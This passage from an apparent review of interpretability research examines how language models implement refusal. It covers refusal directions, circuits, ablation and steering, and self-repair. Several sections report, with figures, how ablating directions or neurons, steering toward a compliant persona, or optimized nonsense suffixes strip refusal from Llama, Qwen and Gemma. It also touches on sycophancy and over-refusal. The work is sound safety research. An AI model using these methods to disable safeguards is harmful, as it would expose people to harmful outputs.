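F = (m(circuit only) − m(corrupt)) / (m(clean) − m(corrupt))

N = (m(clean) − m(circuit ablated)) / (m(clean) − m(corrupt))

where m is the quantity of interest, in this case the refusal coordinate. In the circuit-only run, the chosen edges carry their clean values and all others their corrupt values. In the circuit-ablated run, it is the other way around. A high F means that the circuit is sufficient to restore the coordinate, and a high N that it is necessary for it.

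A circuit of 699 of the 260,956 candidate edges (0.27%) reached an F of 98.8% and an N of 93.9%. These edges form complete paths from the start of the network to the coordinate. To measure the effect on behavior, the researchers tested a separate set, the 3,000 highest-scoring edges, whether or not they formed complete paths. The model normally refused 93.8% of 64 harmful requests. It refused 20.3% when the 3,000 edges were ablated and 95.3% when only those edges were kept clean.

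The researchers next tested whether these edges affect refusal through the coordinate. Ablating the edges lowered the log-odds of refusal at the end of the prompt from 4.9 to −9.7, while ablating random sets of the same size left the log-odds above 4.5. Restoring only the coordinate at layer 15, a single number at each token of the prompt, brought the log-odds back to 4.1, recovering 94.2% of the loss. In Qwen2.5-7B, then, a small set of edges affects refusal almost entirely through one direction, which connects the single-direction account with the search for parts. The restoration test did not cover full answers.

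Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu studied how steering spreads through a model's connections. Steering the model away from refusal lowered its refusal rate from 98.4% to 3.1%. When they let the steering spread only through a circuit of 8,000 connections, 4.1% of the candidates, the rate still fell to 9.4%. Blocking those connections canceled the steering completely. When they used a random set of the same size instead, steering through it did not reproduce the effect, and blocking it did not cancel the effect.

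They warn that a circuit that carries the effect of steering is not necessarily the one that normally produces refusal, since steering may work through parts that the unaltered model does not use to refuse. The reconstruction circuit has a similar limitation, because its corrupt run comes from ablating the direction rather than from replacing a harmful request with a harmless one. The 699 edges therefore show how the coordinate can return after it is artificially removed, but not how a request leads the model to refuse.

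Their parallel experiments on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, illustrate the difference between controlling a behavior and explaining it. A circuit of 2,998 edges transmitted steering along a sycophancy direction measured over the model's responses, but even 14,656 edges did not rebuild the corresponding coordinate to the researchers' standard of 85%. Replacing only that coordinate with its value under an instruction not to be sycophantic removed 30% of the difference that the instruction makes, while replacing the whole state removed 81%. The method evidently does not find a compact reconstruction circuit for every behavior, so finding one for refusal is informative, though the result comes from a single model.

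### Refusal circuits in pretrained models

Base models already refuse some harmful requests, as Kissane and colleagues found. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvo*, asked whether these refusals come from a circuit that exists before safety training. Like *SafeSeek*, they trained on-off switches with the model's weights frozen, but only for the MLPs, where they counted each row of a weight matrix as one neuron. The switches minimized

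L = L(refusal, circuit) + L(harmful answer, complement) + λ × size

The first term is low if the selected neurons produce refusals when the other MLP neurons are off. The second is low if the remaining neurons produce harmful answers when the selected ones are off. The last term keeps the number of selected neurons small.

The resulting circuits contained 0.74 to 0.80% of the MLP neurons in Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The paper describes them as less than 1% of the parameters, but the isolated circuits also rely on all of the model's attention components. The ablation test used an instruction-tuned version of Mistral, so only the results for the other two models are evidence about pretraining. The test used 159 requests from HarmBench and, as a control, one random set of neurons per model, the same size as the circuit. Separate classifiers scored refusals and harmful answers,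 so the percentages for the two need not add up to 100%.

| Model | Measure | Intact | Circuit ablated | Random neurons ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Refusals | 55% | 0% | 38% |
| Llama-3-8B | Harmful answers | 48% | 91% | 49% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Refusals | 61% | 1% | 23% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Harmful answers | 33% | 89% | 64% |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | Refusals | 36% | 1% | 42% |
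| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | Harmful answers | 42% | 88% | 35% |

In Llama, the circuit clearly matters more for refusal than random neurons do. The evidence from Qwen is less clear, because ablating random neurons increased harmful answers by more than half as much as ablating the circuit did. Qwen's refusal may be so fragile that almost any ablation of this size weakens it.

The circuits are also not unique. *SafeEvo* ran independent searches at a single checkpoint of Llama and found circuits that shared only 26% of their neurons on average, although each could produce refusal. When it followed the circuit through early safety training, successive circuits overlapped by 78 to 98%, partly because each search started from the previous result. The most cautious interpretation is that a pretrained model contains many small sets of neurons that can produce refusal, and that each search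 finds one of them.

### Whether the circuits refuse harmless requests too

The *SafeEvo* circuits refused all 50 harmful prompts when all other MLP neurons were turned off, while the intact models refused 48%, 35% and 16% of them. The researchers did not report how the isolated circuits respond to harmless requests. If the circuits also answered those, the result would be strong evidence that they are sufficient for refusal. But the circuits' training objective uses only harmful requests and so does not penalize over-refusal, which gives little reason to expect them to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

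The perfect score is a reason for doubt, because a circuit should reproduce the behavior of the model it comes from, and these circuits refuse two to six times as often as their models do. They may recognize harm or may just have an extremely low threshold for refusing.

In *SafeSeek*, an isolated circuit with 0.32% of Llama's heads and 1.38% of its neurons gave no harmful answers. The researchers treat this as near-perfect refusal, but they counted only harmful answers, so a circuit that produced gibberish would score just as well. The circuit isolated in Qwen contained a larger share of the neurons, 9.1%.

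The same paper shows that a better test is possible. The researchers trained other copies of the models to refuse whenever a secret trigger phrase appeared, then isolated the circuit responsible. That circuit refused 100% of inputs with the phrase and almost none without it. A comparable test of a safety circuit would use harmful requests and harmless ones with similar wording.

*SafeEvo* tests harmless requests in a later experiment, but with whole models. The researchers trained Llama to refuse while changing only the weights of the circuit's neurons. It then refused 1.6% of 250 harmless XSTest requests worded to sound dangerous, up from 0.8%. Changing these neurons therefore need not make a model refuse indiscriminately, though the rest of the network was active and may have distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. The share of harmful answers on HarmBench fell from 50% to an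 average of 5% over four training runs. Training the same number of randomly chosen neurons lowered it to 20%, so refusal can also be trained into other neurons, though less effectively.

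## The view that refusal is made of many redundant parts

Different searches of the same model can find different refusal circuits, which is one reason to call refusal distributed or redundant. These terms can refer to any of four claims: that several directions control refusal, that models have several kinds of refusal, that refusal happens in several stages, or that backup parts preserve refusal when one part fails. Evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others, and proponents of the single-direction account answer each claim differently.

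### Several directions

A difference in means cannot show whether unrelated directions would work equally well. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for such directions in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. They started from a random direction and used gradient descent to adjust it in small steps toward three goals. Adding the direction should make the model refuse harmless requests, ablating it should make the model answer harmful ones, and ablating it should leave answers to harmless requests unchanged.

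Ablating the optimized directions weakened refusal about as well as ablating differences in means, but it lowered TruthfulQA scores 40% less on average. In Gemma 2 2B, the score fell from 55.8 to 51.4 with the optimized direction and to 47.8 with the difference in means. Some of the loss that Arditi and colleagues measured on this benchmark therefore probably came from unrelated content in the difference in means.

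The researchers then looked for whole regions of directions that control refusal, which they call concept cones. A cone contains every mixture of a few basis directions in which no weight is negative:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ ≥ 0 and at least one above 0

The basis directions b have length one and are perpendicular to each other. Their weights cannot be negative, because subtracting one refusal direction could cancel the effect of another. With two basis directions, the cone is therefore a quarter of a plane.

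Wollschläger and colleagues tested each cone by drawing 256 directions from it and ablating them one at a time. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, but the weakest directions in a cone became less effective as the number of dimensions grew. In Gemma 2 2B, performance dropped markedly beyond four dimensions. Larger Qwen models supported more dimensions than smaller ones, perhaps because their longer state vectors (5,120 numbers in the 14B model, 1,536 in the 1.5B model) have room for more perpendicular directions that work.

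A cone alone does not show that its directions act through separate mechanisms. Even perpendicular directions can interact, because ablating one changes the input to later layers, which may then write less of the other. The researchers observed this when they optimized a direction perpendicular to the difference in means: ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter standard, representational independence. Directions λ and μ meet it if, at every layer considered,

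cos(x, λ) = cos(x with μ ablated, λ)

and the same equation holds with λ and μ exchanged. Here x is the model's state, and cos is the cosine similarity. Ablating one direction must leave the state's alignment with the other as it was.

The search found several directions that approximately met this standard, relative both to the difference in means and to each other. Directions found later tended to be less effective, but all of them weakened refusal more than random directions did. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating the directions together worked better with each one added, and ablating four worked better than ablating the difference in means. Ablating several differences in means from different layers together did not produce a similar gain. The combined effect is the study's best evidence for separate mechanisms, although several partial disruptions of one mechanism could also produce it.

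Supporters of the single-direction account can object that Wollschläger and colleagues trained all these directions to reproduce the effects of the same original one, the difference in means. The researchers generated the target answers for gradient descent by ablating that direction to get harmful answers and adding it to get refusals. They acknowledge that using the same targets throughout may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

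Optimization can also find directions that change a model's behavior but that the model doesn't normally use. As a partial check, the researchers optimized nonsense suffixes that suppressed one of the independent directions, which shows that text can influence it. The suffixes stopped refusal in 36% of cases, about as often as ablating that direction did. However, such suffixes are very unlike ordinary requests. The cones establish that the difference in means is not the only direction with these effects, but Arditi and colleagues had not claimed it was.

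### Several kinds of refusal

Refusals for reasons other than harm may work differently. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares eleven categories of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Six concern safety or content policy, two concern things the model cannot do, two concern unclear requests, and one is over-refusal. For each category, the researchers computed a difference in means between 32 prompts from that category and 32 harmless prompts.

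In Gemma, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few were nearly perpendicular. Sampling noise cannot explain values this low, because directions computed from different samples of the same category had an average similarity of at least 0.95.

Yet steering along these directions had nearly the same effect. The test set contained 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, chosen so that the model refused half of each without steering. Steering Gemma along any of the eleven directions raised the refusal rate to between 92 and 100% for harmful requests and between 93 and 100% for harmless ones. Steering evidently moved the refusal threshold without helping the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

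The similarity is partly a ceiling effect, because any two directions look alike once both make the model refuse almost everything. The directions differed where steering stayed below that ceiling. The direction for incomplete requests raised refusal of harmful requests to only 65% in Llama and left it at 50% in Qwen.

The directions also affected how the model refused. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model steered along the direction for incomplete requests replied that it did not understand. Steering along the direction for requests that treat the model as a person made it answer that an AI is not capable of stealing. In Gemma, every refusal under this direction cited the model's limits, whereas 88% of refusals under the direction for crime cited safety or ethics. The pattern was less clear in the other models.

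To find out what the directions have in common, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's internal state as a sum of a few features drawn from a very long list. They ranked the features for each category by

Δ = f(refused) − f(answered)

where f(refused) is the share of correctly refused prompts on which a feature is active, and f(answered) the same share for correctly answered harmless prompts. A small core of features ranked high in all eleven categories. Widely shared features include some for harmful requests, prohibited content and disinformation. A long tail of other features ranked high in only one or a few categories, such as those for legal disclaimers or for short replies like "I don't understand". Steering along the average of a category's top ten features again raised refusal of harmful and harmless requests together, while random features had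 a much weaker effect.

A shared core could explain how different directions can have similar effects. Suppose two directions are unit vectors, each the sum of the same core and its own tail, with the core and both tails mutually perpendicular. If the core has length a, the cosine similarity between the directions is a². A similarity of 0.5 would then mean a core of length about 0.71, so steering strongly along either direction would add a large amount of the core.

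The ablation results are less uniform. On a pool of requests the models normally refuse, ablating the direction computed from a general set of unsafe prompts (the safety direction) stopped only 12.5% of refusals in Qwen, 14.1% in Llama and 1.8% in Gemma. Ablating a single direction computed from a mixture of all eleven categories stopped 87.1%, 69.5% and 81.1%, respectively. Elsewhere, the researchers report that ablating the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals and left 30 to 50% of non-safety refusals. That is hard to reconcile with the low figures for the pool, so the effect of ablating the safety direction remains uncertain.

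The mixed direction supports the single-direction account, because one direction can evidently control most refusals of many kinds if the prompts used to find it are varied enough. But 13 to 30% of refusals remained after it was removed, and a direction taken from one kind of refusal cannot control every kind.

The categories also differ in topic, which may make their directions look less similar than the underlying refusals are. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* with 213 sets of four matched prompts. A typical template is a question about how to find a target's phone number. The model should say that it does not know if the target is fictional, and refuse for safety or privacy reasons if the target is real but sensitive. Each of these two versions has a nearly identical control that the model can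 answer. The researchers tested Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and a copy of each that they had trained further on both kinds of refusal.

In all six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal were closely aligned, with a peak cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79. Son and colleagues also report that 0.92 to 0.95 of each direction's length lies along the line halfway between them. These figures add little because they follow from the cosine similarity, and even perpendicular directions would score 0.71.

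A probe trained to separate safety refusals from their controls classified 80 to 86% of the knowledge prompts correctly, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals classified only 58 to 63% of the safety prompts correctly, where chance is 50%. Compared with safety refusals, knowledge refusals apparently rely less on the shared signal and more on signals of their own.

Son and colleagues conclude that models "commit, then specify", meaning that they first commit to refusing and then settle on a reason in the last layers. The shared direction promotes words such as "sorry", while the difference between the two directions separates "presently" from "illegal" and "privacy". The order of these steps is less certain than the overlap, because the researchers measured the reason-specific signal by its absolute size, which tends to grow with depth along with the residual stream. The probes also show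 a difference between the two kinds from the early layers onward. If the account is right, it supports a single direction for the decision to refuse, with other directions mainly affecting the explanation.

### Several stages

Zhao and colleagues argued that models represent harmfulness and refusal along separate directions. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* extends the comparison to GPT-OSS-20B. A harmfulness direction at the end of the request separated harmful from harmless requests very well (d′ = 5.0), but it was nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction found later in the prompt (cosine similarity = 0.16).

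The same paper examines how much a model's moral knowledge affects refusal. The researcher paired requests that have similar wording but differ in harm, then copied part of OLMo-3 7B's internal state from one request to the other. The copied part came from a moral subspace, a set of directions that distinguish morally loaded text from neutral text. Copying one dimension reproduced 5% of the full effect on moral judgment, and copying 16 reproduced 66%. For refusal, the share reached 27% at three dimensions and then leveled off. Copying a single harm direction reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal.

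Refusal in OLMo thus seems to depend more on a narrow signal of harm than on the model's broader representation of morality. However, the estimate is based on 42 pairs of requests, and the confidence interval for one measure of the difference between judgment and refusal includes zero. In Llama-3.1-8B, copying the moral subspace reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgment, so refusal in that model draws on moral content more broadly. Removing Llama's refusal direction also lowered its accuracy on moral judgments from 75% to 60%, while removing OLMo's did not lower its accuracy.

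The two stages also develop differently in OLMo. The moral subspace was almost fully formed by the end of pretraining, and later training rotated it without rebuilding it. But the base model's harmful-minus-harmless direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with the chat model's refusal direction. Du and colleagues also found a low similarity in Llama.

In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) placed a further stage after the decision to refuse. They studied how persona affects refusal in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They took the difference between a model's internal states when it was instructed to answer fully and when it was instructed to withhold information, and called this a compliant persona direction. Adding it at layer 20 lowered the refusal rate on 313 harmful requests from 97.4% to 1.6% in Llama and from 69.0% to 31.9% in Qwen.

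Most of Llama's lost refusals gave way to responses that the researchers call degenerate, mostly incoherent or off-topic text. These made up 56% of its responses, while classifiers judged 42% harmful. The degenerate category covers any response that neither contains a stock refusal phrase nor counts as harmful, so it may include some refusals phrased in unusual words.

Zhong and Li argue that the persona blocks the expression of refusal rather than the decision to refuse. Adding the refusal direction at layer 14 along with the persona left refusal at 2.6% in Llama, but adding it at layer 22 raised refusal to 42.8%. However, when the direction was added at layer 14, classifiers labeled 96% of responses harmful, yet a separate judge found almost no harmful information in them (0.01 on a scale from 0 to 3). The layer 14 addition may have disrupted the text in some other way, in which case its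 failure to restore refusal is weak evidence about where the persona acts.

The researchers also removed the persona direction at various layers while still adding it at layer 20:

| Condition | Refusal in Llama | Refusal in Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Persona added, not removed | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Removed at layer 18 | 1.9% | 28.1% |
| Removed at layer 20 | 96.8% | 67.1% |
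| Removed at layer 22 | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Removed at layer 24 | 49.8% | 38.3% |

Zhong and Li take this as evidence that persona controls refusal in a narrow band of late layers. But removing the direction at layer 20 only undoes the addition, and removing it at layer 18 is too early to affect it. The table shows how late the added vector can still be canceled, not where persona influences refusal in an unaltered model. A more direct test would be to remove the persona direction from a model where it was not artificially added, such as one prompted to adopt a compliant persona.

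The persona direction is also not fully separate from refusal. Several of the instructions to withhold information explicitly told the model to refuse, and the resulting direction points slightly away from the refusal direction (cosine similarity −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen). Adding a large amount of the persona direction therefore subtracts some of the refusal direction, though the researchers reasonably note that the overlap is too small for simple cancellation to be the obvious explanation.

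Refusal can involve several stages and still depend on a single direction, which could carry the result of an earlier assessment of harm to the later layers that turn it into words. The circuits that Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu traced in Qwen2.5-7B have this form, with many connections leading into and out of one coordinate. However, the stages give reason to doubt that a refusal direction measures whether the model represents a request as harmful.

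### Spare parts

Redundancy is a stronger claim than the other three. It means that removing one part leaves the behavior in place because other parts can also produce it. A behavior can have many contributing parts and still fail when one is missing.

GPT-OSS-20B is the main example of a model in which removing one direction fails. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports results for three directions. Ablating one taken from the end of the prompt removed only 4% of refusals, and ablating one from the last token of the chain of thought removed none. Ablating a third, averaged over the chain of thought, removed 88%, but only by making the output incoherent.

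These failures rule out only three candidate directions. Yamaguchi and colleagues weakened refusal in the same model by ablating single directions, though in a small test. GPT-OSS may also be a poor test of redundancy inside the network, because it can reconsider its decision as it writes. When the researcher supplied reasoning that argued for refusal, the model refused all seven harmless requests tested. Reasoning that argued for answering reversed six of ten refusals, and five of ten in a repeat. If the decision depends partly on the text the model has written, refusal could persist after ablating a direction even if the network had no redundant parts.

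In OLMo-3, many attention heads write along the refusal direction. The top head accounts for 11.7% of the heads' specific contribution, the top ten for 45%, and the top 67 for 80%. MLPs supply another 38% of what the model writes along the direction. This is strong evidence that refusal is distributed across components, but not that those components are redundant, since many small contributions may all be needed to reach the refusal threshold.

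Even if many components contribute to refusal, they may all write to the same direction. Editing the refusal direction out of the weights lowered the refusal rate on new harmful requests from 57.5% to 0% in OLMo and from 100% to 0% in Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 90% to 47.5% in Llama-3.1-8B. The remaining refusals could come from other mechanisms, but the form of the intervention probably matters as well, because Du and colleagues reduced refusal in the same Llama model to 1% by ablating a single direction.

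Another argument for redundancy comes from leaving one layer out of the ablation. In Llama-3.1-8B, ablating the refusal direction at layer 12 stops more refusals than ablating it at any other single layer. Ablating each layer's own refusal direction at all 32 layers stopped 97% of refusals on 100 harmful requests, and doing the same at every layer except 12 stopped 98%. On the face of it, layer 12 is unnecessary and refusal is spread redundantly over the other layers.

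However, layer 12 still writes what it normally writes when it is spared from ablation. The result therefore shows that ablation can succeed without targeting layer 12, not that the model can refuse without it. If layer 12 could sustain refusal alone, sparing it should have preserved some refusals.

Even that conclusion would be too quick, because ablation at layer 13 may erase what layer 12 has just written. Neighboring layers share a residual stream, so their directions are likely to be similar. Suppose that layer 12 leaves a component of size k along its own direction, and that this direction has a cosine similarity of c with the one at layer 13. After ablation at layer 13, the amount left along layer 12's direction is

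k(1 − c²)

If c is 0.95, about a tenth of k remains, and ablation at later layers can reduce it further. Zhong and Li's experiment shows a similar effect with a different direction. Removing the persona two layers after it was added restored most of Llama's refusals, and removing it four layers later restored about half.

The component search by Siu and colleagues avoided this problem because a spared component's contribution stayed in the stream. Sparing any one component at the start still made almost no difference, so no single component could sustain refusal. This again suggests that refusal depends on many contributions together, rather than on backups that could each sustain it alone.

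A direct test of redundancy removes one part and leaves the rest alone. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports a test that ablated OLMo's refusal direction at layer 16 only. Refusals of 100 harmful requests rose from 62 to 78. The model newly refused 33 requests and newly answered 17, all in coherent text, so half of its decisions changed. Ablating each of five random directions changed none. Later layers may have written the refusal direction again, but such self-repair should have restored most of the original decisions.

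## Why the same model can look both sparse and distributed

Suppose that on a harmful request, ten components each write 0.5 along one direction, for a total of 5, and that the model refuses when the total is above 3. Removing one component leaves 4.5, so the model still refuses. Removing five leaves 2.5, and removing the direction itself leaves 0, so in both cases the model answers. Refusal in this model lies along one direction, but ten components contribute to it and no single one is necessary.

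Different experiments on this model would support different accounts of refusal. Ablating directions would reveal a single direction. Ablating components one at a time would have no visible effect on refusal, which could be mistaken for redundancy. Stopping refusal requires removing at least four components, and 210 different sets of four would work. Sustaining it requires at least seven components, and 120 different sets of seven would work. Two random sets of four share only 1.6 components on average, so a single mechanism could produce circuits with low overlap, like those *SafeEvo* found in Llama.

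Refusal can therefore depend on one direction even if many components produce it. Researchers still disagree about two predictions. One is that, if refusal depends on one direction, a model should answer harmful requests whenever its activation along that direction is held at the value it has for a harmless request. The other is that, if a few parts produce refusal, the rest of the model should be unable to refuse without them. Much of the remaining disagreement comes from differences in how researchers remove parts, what they compare the result with, and what they count as refusal.

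### Self-repair

In real models, unlike in the example, the other components often react when one is missing. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated layers of a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family as it completed 1,209 factual prompts. They compared each layer's direct effect, what its own output adds to the logit of the top token, with its total effect, how far that logit falls when later layers can respond to the ablation. For most layers the total effect was smaller, although it should be at least as large because ablation also deprives later layers of input. When one attention layer was missing, a later one often contributed more, and late MLPs that normally lower the top token's logit lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit.

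Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single heads on ordinary text and defined

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it overshot, and the model did better without the head. Part of it was only a side effect of normalization. Before computing logits, the model divides its final state by a factor proportional to the state's length. Removing a head usually shortens the state, so the model divides by a smaller factor, which amplifies whatever is left. By a rough estimate, this offset about 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

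The word "repair" may also mislead, because parts of a model oppose each other even when nothing is missing. In five of seven model families, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote, in ordinary runs. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such standing opposition explains self-repair. They had four chat models judge whether statements were true, varied the signal in the one or two neurons that mattered most, and measured what later units contributed to the verdict:

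E(λ) = own + γλ

λ is the strength of the signal: 1 in the intact model, 0 with no signal, and −1 with the signal of the opposite verdict. "Own" is what the unit contributes regardless of that signal, and γ is a fixed coupling. Of 81 later units, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those had a negative γ. These 52 units counteract the main neurons in the intact model, and this effect weakens as the signal does. The study covers only one task and one answer token.

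The formula also shows why a search that tests each part once can undercount the parts that contribute. A unit whose own contribution is 0.5 and whose γ is −0.5 contributes nothing in the intact model, so ablating it there would make it look irrelevant, but it contributes 0.5 once the signal is gone.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured this problem in GPT-2 small, on a task where the model must choose between two names to complete a sentence. Removing the three main heads lowered the correct name's margin over the other by 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensated. Ablating heads one at a time in the intact model barely distinguished the backups from other heads (AUROC 0.603). Comparing each head's effect before and after removing the main heads distinguished them well (0.941). When the researchers froze the heads identified by this comparison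 at their original outputs, removing the main heads did far more damage.

These experiments concern facts, names and ordinary text, so a 70% recovery in factual recall does not show how much refusal a model would restore. The evidence on refusal is thinner. Siu and colleagues removed components step by step because removing one can change the apparent role of the others. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) identifies attention heads that suppress refusal in reasoning models.

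### What replaces the removed part

Researchers can replace a component's output with zero, with its average over a set of prompts (mean ablation), or with its value on another prompt (resample ablation). *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes zero as an arbitrary value.

The choice can decide the result. Suppose that the ten components each write 0.5 on harmful requests and 0.2 on harmless ones, for which the total of 2 is too low for refusal. Ahmad and colleagues place every replacement value v on the scale of λ:

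λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

In this formula, m is the midpoint between the component's values on the two contrasting prompts (0.35), and Δ is its value on the contrasting prompt minus its value on the original one (0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3). Replacing five of the ten components on a harmful request then gives:

| Replacement | v | λ | Total | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −2.33 | 2.5 | Answers |
| Value on a harmless request | 0.2 | −1 | 3.5 | Refuses |
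| Average over both kinds | 0.35 | 0 | 4.25 | Refuses |
| Value on another harmful request | 0.5 | 1 | 5 | Refuses |

Only zero ablation stops refusal, and it does so by pushing the components far below their level on harmless requests. In real models, λ also varies from prompt to prompt, so the strength of the intervention varies even when a researcher uses the same method throughout.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) found that seemingly minor changes in the ablation alter scores for how well a circuit reproduces a model's behavior. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), which selects attention heads for work on low-resource languages, removing the selected heads still did the most damage on average when zero ablation replaced mean ablation. But scores for keeping only a chosen set of heads became less consistent, possibly because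 zeroing the other heads also removed interference.

How much the safety heads identified by Zhou and colleagues seemed to matter depended largely on the kind of ablation used. Directional ablation is a form of zero ablation. In the example, it sets the value along the direction to 0, whereas a harmless request would leave it at 2. Setting the value to 2 instead would be a fairer test of whether the model needs the harmful signal.

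### Random and matched controls

The usual control, a random intervention of the same size, can itself change the outcome. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered OLMo along a direction for the narrative category SOCIAL. At two of the higher strengths, a random direction lowered the outcome by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points compared with no steering. The SOCIAL direction still moved it 18 to 34 points from the random baseline. A single random direction is a limited control, though, because another might behave differently.

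Removing random sets of heads or neurons also tends to do less damage than removing chosen ones, so random sets are a weak control. Gong and colleagues therefore searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the main heads in damage to the task, change in the output and depth in the network. Removing these sets did not expose the backups (AUROC 0.40). A comparable control for safety neurons would be other neurons whose removal disturbs the model's output just as much. Such a control matters because *SafeEvo* found that, in Qwen, intervening on even unmatched random neurons substantially weakened refusal.

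Repeating the search is another way to check whether a circuit is unique. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) obtained substantially different circuits from one method by changing only the order in which it visited heads within a layer, and from another by changing only the names in the prompts. More than one circuit can also pass an ablation test. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) searched five Pythia models with varied inputs and obtained 75 circuits. Ablating the circuit reduced accuracy to 0% in 69 cases and to 0.44% in the other six.

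How consistently a search locates refusal seems to depend on the size of the units it examines. When Siu and colleagues broke ties in their search at random, a core of 8 to 12 attention and MLP components remained in each model. The sets of neurons in *SafeEvo* were much less stable. A stable set of layers can evidently contain many interchangeable sets of neurons, though the two studies used different models and search methods.

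### Pathways the model does not normally use

An intervention can also change behavior through a pathway that is inactive when the model runs normally. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) calls this an interpretability illusion. It arises in patching, which copies part of an internal state from one run into another. The paper's simplest example is a network that turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and adds twice the second value to the third, so it outputs x. The first value has no effect on the output, and the second is always 0.

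With an input of 1, the hidden state is (1, 0, 1). A researcher then replaces the part of the state along the diagonal between the first two values with the same part from a run with an input of 5. The state becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch produces exactly the output expected for an input of 5, even though the third value, which normally carries the signal, has not changed.

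They found a similar case in GPT-2 small. Patching a trained direction inside one MLP reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while patching the whole MLP slightly increased it. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. They think directions in the residual stream are less prone to this problem, which is somewhat reassuring for research on refusal.

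Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this test also rejects good explanations. In the three-value network, patching the third value alone is correct and gives 5. Removing the part of that direction that cannot affect the output reduces the result to 1.8, so the correct direction fails too. They regard such effects as facts about distributed representations, not illusions. The trained MLP direction also changed the model's prediction in at most 4.2% of cases, which they count as a failure to find relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that a component can contribute substantially to a behavior even if it doesn't change the final answer by itself.

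*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compares the effect of patching a direction with the effect of patching the whole state at the same place. In a linear approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. Training a direction for the largest possible effect tends to select such a part. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching one trained direction in the last state before the output moved the model's judgment of a movie review three times as far as patching the whole state did. The comparison detects inflated effects but can miss other wrong directions, such as the diagonal in the three-value network, which has exactly the same effect as the whole state.

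A refusal direction computed as a difference in means is less prone to this problem. Tanyel and Ayvaz show that, under simplifying assumptions, patching such a direction has no excess effect in the linear approximation. Their result concerns patching in base models, so it does not carry over directly to ablation or steering in chat models. The directions that Wollschläger and colleagues optimized, and the trained switches of *SafeSeek* and *SafeEvo*, are more suspect because training selected them for their effects.

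### What the experiment counts as refusal

A test of only the first token can miss an intervention's effect on the whole response. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) added a harm direction at layer 10 of a multilingual model. In a single pass, which tests only the first token, this raised the log-probability of refusal tokens by 1.7 at that layer, but the effect vanished before the output. Adding the direction at every generated token restored refusal, with a recovery score of 0.65.

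Researchers also need to separate the decision to refuse from the stock phrases that often accompany it. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) does this well. A judge first checks whether the answer gives usable help toward the harmful goal. If it does, the answer counts as compliance, even if it includes warnings or apologies. Otherwise, an explicit refusal or a safe redirection counts as refusal, and degenerate repetition counts as neither.

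*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) observes that refusal may fail because the model no longer represents the request as harmful, or because it still does but no longer acts on that representation. Even a correct refusal rate cannot show which of these happened. Finding a part that matters for recognizing harm is different from finding one that turns recognition into refusal.

The prompts used to find a circuit matter as much as the scoring. In GPT-2, *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested one circuit found on the name task and another found on sequence completion. Each failed on the other task, with scores of 0.14 and −0.15, where 1 means reproducing the full model. A circuit found on an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.84 on names and 0.46 on sequences. A refusal circuit found on requests for malware and weapons may likewise be small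 because the prompts are narrow. The direction from eleven mixed categories of refusal stopped far more refusals than the safety direction did, which is consistent with this explanation.

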